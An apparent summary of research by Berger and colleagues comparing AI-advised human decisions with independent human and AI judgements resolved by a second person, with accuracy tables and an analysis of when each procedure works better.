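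| Person's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Advice, neutral criterion | Advice, best criterion | Independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 89.6% |
| 70% | 90% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 86.8% |
| 51% | 87% | 78.4% | 87.2% | 69.5% |

Berger and colleagues applied both methods to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. Independent judgements were more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

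The researchers attribute this to people's difficulty telling right advice from wrong and their reluctance to accept advice. Judging by the pooled averages, reluctance seems to have mattered more. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected 80% of its wrong answers but also 66% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of −0.6. The second person in the independent procedure sided against 47% of wrong answers and 29% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of 0.3. The second person was hardly better at telling right answers from wrong, but sided with the AI more often, and the AI was right in most disagreements. This is only a rough diagnosis, because averages across such different tasks can hide differences in sensitivity within each task.

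Independent judgement fails when people can barely do the task. In one dataset, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, compared with 87% for the AI. In three versions of that experiment with added explanations, AI advice led to better results than independent judgements. Having a weak second person is a more general problem. People did slightly better with AI advice than when paired with a weak partner.

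The procedure is also less suitable when the main purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes. On cases that the AI got wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If the AI's errors are much more harmful than people's, the procedure may do more damage despite its higher average accuracy.

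Independent judgment also takes work, because the first person has to judge every case without help, and a second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The procedure requires two answers that can be compared, such as a radiologist's and an AI's on whether a scan shows cancer, or a person's and an automated check's on whether a command is safe. A reviewer who receives 500 lines of new code cannot write another 500 for comparison.
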